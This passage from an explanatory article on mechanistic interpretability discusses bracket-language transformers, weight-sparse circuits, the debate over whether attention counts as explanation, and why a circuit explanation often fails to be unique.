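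Huang and colleagues also looked at six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at lengths seen in training but poor at longer ones. No program could match these networks, perhaps only because their mistakes on long strings were erratic. When the researchers required a match only at the training lengths, three of the six could be simplified. The other three still could not, so a network can be almost perfect on its training distribution without containing any short program that this method can find.

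### Different circuits, sometimes the same program

A program can leave out unimportant differences between networks, such as which head or layer does a particular job. To see how often this happens, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting weights for each of the eight tasks that had programs. They did not do this for the bracket languages.

On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, all ten networks were converted into programs. Pruning left seven different circuits, but they all gave the same program, so comparing circuits would have overstated how much these networks differ.

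For copying a string in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, seven of the ten networks yielded a total of four different programs. The program also changed within a single training run. At step 3,300, the network found its position in the string by adding two attention scores, one for each of the last two symbols. By the end of training, it used a feed-forward network to combine three neighbouring symbols into one variable and matched on that variable. The change barely showed in accuracy on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, which was 99.8% at step 3,300 and 99.7% at the end of training.

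### Training a network to be sparse

Researchers can also train a network that is simpler from the start, instead of simplifying a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 small tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

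One task was to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. The circuit has three steps:

1. The embedding of `[` activates an "open bracket detector".
2. A head in layer 2 with nearly uniform attention averages the detector over all the tokens so far.
3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold and, if it is high enough, makes the model predict `]]`.

This circuit counts by averaging, like the program for Dyck(1, 4), but it doesn't correct for context length. In a context of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates flat lists from nested ones. But in a context of 20 tokens, two open brackets give an average of only 0.1, so the circuit classifies a nested list as flat.

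Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the unpruned model, which closed long nested lists with a single `]`. An unmatched `[` in an earlier code comment caused the opposite mistake. These results support the interpretation more strongly than a match on familiar inputs would, because the researchers used it to predict errors they had not yet seen.

### Whether sparsity reveals a solution or selects one

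The sparse model appears to count brackets with uniform attention, but a dense model may not do the same. Uniform attention needs no nonzero query or key weights, so a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours it, whatever a dense network would have learned. The pruning method of Huang and colleagues has a similar bias, since it removes attention scores whenever doing so preserves the predictions. Their Dyck(1, 4) network may not have attended uniformly before pruning.

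A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found a case where pruning produced a readable and accurate circuit but removed an important part of how the model worked. The task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence with a name in it. In the full sparse model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended uniformly and still gave the right answer, because the remaining value entries were large only at names.

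Two other results from the replication are just as worrying. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The sensible version needed about 10 nodes. A single model was also pruned 100 times, with only the random seed and data order changed between runs. Many of the resulting circuits failed on sentences with two people of the same gender, although the model itself gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences. So simplifying even a single trained network can produce several solutions, some of which the network does not use.

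The replication replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Its criticism also applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training. The evidence is stronger for the bracket circuit than for the pronoun circuits because predictions based on it were correct for the unpruned model.

One reason Gao and colleagues give for thinking that sparse and dense models work alike is that dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. This is suggestive, but softmax attention to the top of the stack also weakens with length, so a dense model that relied on it could make errors on long lists too.

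The second, more direct reason comes from experiments by Gao and colleagues. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate between its internal states and those of a particular dense model at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the one channel that records whether a string of text began with a single or a double quote. When they translated this change into the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of quote. A similar experiment on predicting a colon or a new line had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and they did not try this on the bracket circuit.

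The readability of sparse models seems to depend on how they were trained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Studying a single weight may therefore work in a network trained to make that possible, while Wen and colleagues' objection to studying single components still applies to ordinary networks. Training a sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of similar ability.

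## What can and cannot be inferred from attention

Wen and colleagues use their bracket networks to argue against the common practice of interpreting transformers by examining single components in isolation, such as one head's attention pattern or one weight matrix. They call such methods myopic. Some of the claims in their argument are much better supported than others.

### The argument and its four claims

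The argument has three premises:

1. Networks that solve a task equally well can have very different attention patterns, including patterns that reflect nothing about the task.
2. Networks that compute different functions can have a weight matrix in common.
3. Ordinary training produces networks with such varied and uninformative patterns.

Wen and colleagues conclude that methods that examine only individual components "are not sufficient for understanding the functionality of a trained Transformer". Four separate claims are at work here, and different evidence bears on each:

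| Claim | Evidence needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attention pattern does not fix the algorithm | Two networks with the same pattern and different algorithms | Proved |
| An unreadable pattern does not mean that the task's structure is absent | One correct network with an unreadable pattern | Proved |
| One component does not determine the whole | Two different networks that share the component | Proved for a single weight matrix, which may be idle in both |
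| Training often produces such cases | Many training runs, with interventions | Mixed |

One attention pattern can allow many algorithms. This doesn't follow from the fact that one task can allow many patterns, because each pattern could still allow only one algorithm. To show it, we need two networks that have the same pattern but do different things. With uniform attention, for example, a network can use the same even weights to track brackets of twenty types or to count brackets of one type. A simpler case is a network whose output doesn't depend on its attention because its last matrix is zero.

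Attention can still rule out algorithms. A position with an attention weight of 0.005 adds only 0.5% of its value vector to the head's output, so little information from that position gets through unless the vector is unusually long. A head with exactly uniform attention averages the value vectors and cannot single out the stack top, so a layer whose only head is uniform does not look up the stack top by attention.

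### Rare patterns and misleading patterns

The evidence for the fourth claim comes from the training runs, because no existence proof can support it. Wen and colleagues' runs mostly produced attention that did not look like a stack, but nearly all the networks in two later studies had the stack-like pattern. How often training produces an unreadable pattern therefore depends on the set-up.

How reliably stack-like attention indicates a stack look-up depends on how many of the networks with the pattern depend on it, not on how common the pattern is. Suppose that 10 of 100 trained networks have stack-like attention and 9 of those 10 depend on it. Inferring a stack look-up from the pattern is then right 90% of the time, even though the pattern is rare. If instead 90 of the 100 have the pattern but only 45 depend on it, the pattern is common but the inference is right only half the time.

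Wen and colleagues emphasise that stack-like patterns are rare, but a rare pattern may still be trustworthy when it appears. Judging that requires knowing what share of the networks with the pattern also use it. The evidence is thin but favourable. Sharma and colleagues report cutting the link to the stack top in four networks, and accuracy fell to chance in all of them. The misleading patterns that Wen and colleagues found came from a different task, copying, which requires no look-up.

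### Counting the value vectors

Another objection is that different attention patterns may express the same algorithm once the values are counted, since a large weight on a tiny value vector achieves nothing. In 2020 Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} W_V x_j \rVert$, instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. (Their version also includes the output matrix that standard attention has.)

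This works rather well on the three small networks that read `([]` in the section on the balance condition. Let the value vectors of `(` and `[` have length 1:

| What the final `]` seems to attend to | Weights on start, `(`, `[`, `]` | Weights times value lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Opening brackets | 1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 | 0, 3/8, 3/8, 3/8 |
| Itself | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 0, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

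The right-hand column is the same in each row except for an overall scale, which LayerNorm removes. By this measure, the three networks do the same thing, even though their attention patterns look unrelated.

The measure still doesn't show how balanced networks work. It gives `[` and `]` the same importance as `(`, although the contributions of `[` and `]` cancel and only `(` affects the prediction. Lengths are never negative, so they can't show that two vectors point in opposite directions. To see the cancellation, one has to add the vectors themselves. The measure can also differ between balanced networks, because a finished pair can make large or small contributions compared with the open brackets, as long as its two halves cancel.

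Some of the variation that Wen and colleagues measured could be between networks that run the same algorithm, which cancels matched brackets and reads the stack from those that remain. It isn't clear how much, because they compared only the attention weights of their 40 networks. This possibility weakens the suggestion that training finds a great variety of algorithms. It doesn't justify interpreting attention alone, because the objection also depends on the value matrix.

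### The dispute of 2019

Researchers had debated a similar question a few years earlier, mostly about text classifiers that added an attention layer to an older type of network. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that replacing a model's attention weights with very different ones often left its prediction nearly unchanged. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), removed attention weights and found that their size was only a noisy guide to which inputs mattered.

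Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one input at a time while leaving the rest of the model alone, so the new weights did not come from any trained model. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by the word.

The bracket experiments partly meet the first objection, since each attention pattern belongs to a complete trained network. On the second objection, Wen and colleagues agree that a claim about attention needs a defined notion of explanation. They use a narrow one, in which a pattern is interpretable if it is stack-like. Under that definition, uniform attention counts as uninterpretable even though the algorithm behind it is easy to state.

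### Circuits

Wen and colleagues say that their results do not contradict mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a particular network. Researchers in this field look for a circuit, a set of heads, feed-forward units and connections that together perform a task. The theorems do not rule out that someone may understand a network by tracing how its components work together, even if most of them have no intuitive meaning on their own. For example, the uniform-attention network can be understood by considering its first layer, values and feed-forward network together.

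The conclusion of *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* applies only to myopic methods, not to all ways of interpreting transformers. It still matters because researchers have relied on such methods. Wen and colleagues cite several studies that drew conclusions from attention patterns or individual weights, and Ebrahimi and colleagues' evidence for a stack in 2020 consisted of attention patterns and their correlation with accuracy.

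### Larger models

Most people interested in interpretability care about models far larger than these. Wen and colleagues argue that their conclusion also applies to larger models because the set of solutions "can only grow" with the size of the network. The constructions still work in a wider network, and the extra layers of a deeper one can pass their input through unchanged. Dropping the requirement of a minimal first layer does not remove any solutions either.

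This is nearly right as a statement about which solutions exist for a fixed task. One gap is the standard GPT architecture, where the extra layers still work but the proof that balance is sufficient no longer applies.

The case for extending this to real language models is much weaker. A wider network may have many more solutions, but they don't matter to someone studying trained networks if training never reaches them. Larger models also learn harder tasks, which rule out some solutions. The bracket languages already suggest this, since a narrow network doesn't have room for all the separate counters that uniform attention needs on a large language. Wen and colleagues also note that researchers often find heads with readable patterns in models trained on natural language. The Dyck results still show that an attention pattern alone proves little, but they can't be used to estimate how often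 patterns mislead in language models.

### Many explanations of one network

Wen and colleagues show that one task has many solutions. Their result leaves open whether studying a single network as a whole, and intervening on it, leads to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that the available data determine them uniquely.

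They trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, with two hidden layers of three units each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they listed every circuit that computed XOR without the rest of the network, then every way to read its units as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 readings each.
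- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of units that matched its intermediate steps. The test was the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Two candidate algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because they count one algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations. XOR is also unusually easy to match by coincidence. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so a unit can match a logic gate by chance much more easily than it could match bracket depth. But the two algorithms are different, and the interventions did not distinguish between them. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the explanations to one either.

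In the same experiments, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. The number fell when a network of fixed size had to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. Size and task difficulty therefore had opposite effects. Large language models are larger and have harder tasks, so these experiments don't settle whether they would have more readings or fewer.

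### Matching any algorithm to any network

An interchange intervention also needs a rule for locating the algorithm's variables inside the network. Researchers usually allow only linear rules, which locate a variable along particular directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, rules without this restriction can match any network perfectly to any algorithm.

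The main reason is that a powerful enough rule can compute the algorithm's variables itself, whether or not the network does. This is possible if different inputs always produce different internal states, because each state then contains everything about the input.

Sutter and colleagues ran an intervention test on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Random models can't do this, but the test still gave a perfect score when it used a flexible rule. As training progressed, simpler rules were enough, so the complexity of the rule may be informative.

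The proof fails if the rules must be linear, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not always be true. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. An intervention alone does not make an explanation trustworthy, because the result also depends on how much freedom the researcher had in describing the network.

### Circuits in pretrained language models

Several studies from 2026 test whether a language model's circuits are unique, although nobody can list every explanation of such a model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire in which a model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba", the intermediate step in the reasoning, when 18 neurons were removed. Yavuz built similar riddles for three smaller models, chose 12 influential neurons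 for each riddle and model, and replaced their activations with those from the question about the intermediate step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect on their own. These cases were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. Someone who had found only one of the two subsets might have called it the mechanism. Both subsets can produce the change, so a complete explanation would mention both, and the ambiguity is therefore not quite the same as in the XOR network.

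A second experiment by Yavuz shows how an ablation can mislead. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model relied on them, but apparently not for anything specific to the question. The control in the bracket experiments, cutting a random link, would not detect such a case.

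It is harder to settle whether different circuits are different explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules. They conclude that the search in the language models had picked different samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

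Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied the search method, the ablation, the measure of success and other settings, using only published options, and obtained 7,561 circuits. A typical pair shared only 4% of their connections, and their functions were uncorrelated. The most common description placed the mechanism in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers.

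Differences in circuit size explain part of that low overlap. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections while others had up to 10,000, and a circuit of 10 can share at most 0.1% of the combined connections with one of 10,000. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in which layers mattered most. The two studies used different tasks, and Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method. Together they suggest that circuits may be fairly stable under a fixed procedure but depend heavily on the choice of procedure.

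### Narrowing down the explanations

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, suggest treating an explanation as an estimate with uncertainty. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. They can narrow the set with stricter tests, usually by adding interventions.

In the bracket networks, activation patching cannot distinguish uniform attention from stack-like attention, but cutting attention to bracket pairs that are already closed could. To design that test, a researcher has to have thought of both algorithms.

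Some of the remaining differences between explanations are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, and that even the full circuit is a trivial interpretation of itself. For example, "it looks up the stack top" and "it scores positions by depth and copies the value with the highest score" can both be true of one network. Explanations are a problem when they contradict each other at the same level. For these cases, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends claiming only what the test supports. An ablation supports the claim that removing a circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts, which is weaker than the claim that the circuit is a key part of how the behaviour arises.

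### Judging an interpretation by its predictions

Li and colleagues propose instead judging an interpretation by whether it predicts how the network treats unseen inputs, even if it does not describe the true mechanism. They compare this to an instrument's engineering tolerances, which tell the user where it may fail. Philosophers of science call this position instrumentalism, the view that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations. Realists, by contrast, want the theory's parts to correspond to real things.

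They also doubt that interventions should be considered the gold standard. They compare them to gene editing, which can trigger a cell's defences against cancer. The cells that survive the edit are more likely to have faulty defences, which distorts the experiment. Cutting an attention link has a similar side effect, because later parts of the network receive a mixture that may never have occurred in training.

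If two explanations fit the same data but predict different answers on longer strings, testing the network on those strings will distinguish them. If they agree on every possible string, the choice between them matters only to someone who wants to change the network, not to someone who just wants to predict its output. For example, a stack-like network and a uniform one might agree on every string, yet editing the value of `]` would ruin the second and hardly affect the first.

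Prediction is also possible without much understanding. In Li and colleagues' experiments, some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it. An instrumentalist can accept this, but it would not satisfy anyone who hoped to learn how the network checks nesting.

Predicting the behavior of a single large model, with no similar networks to compare it with, requires an account of how the model works. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a bracket-counting circuit to predict their model's errors on long lists. Their account drew on the embedding, two attention heads and a threshold. The first head's attention pattern was nearly uniform, and they could not have predicted the errors from it alone.
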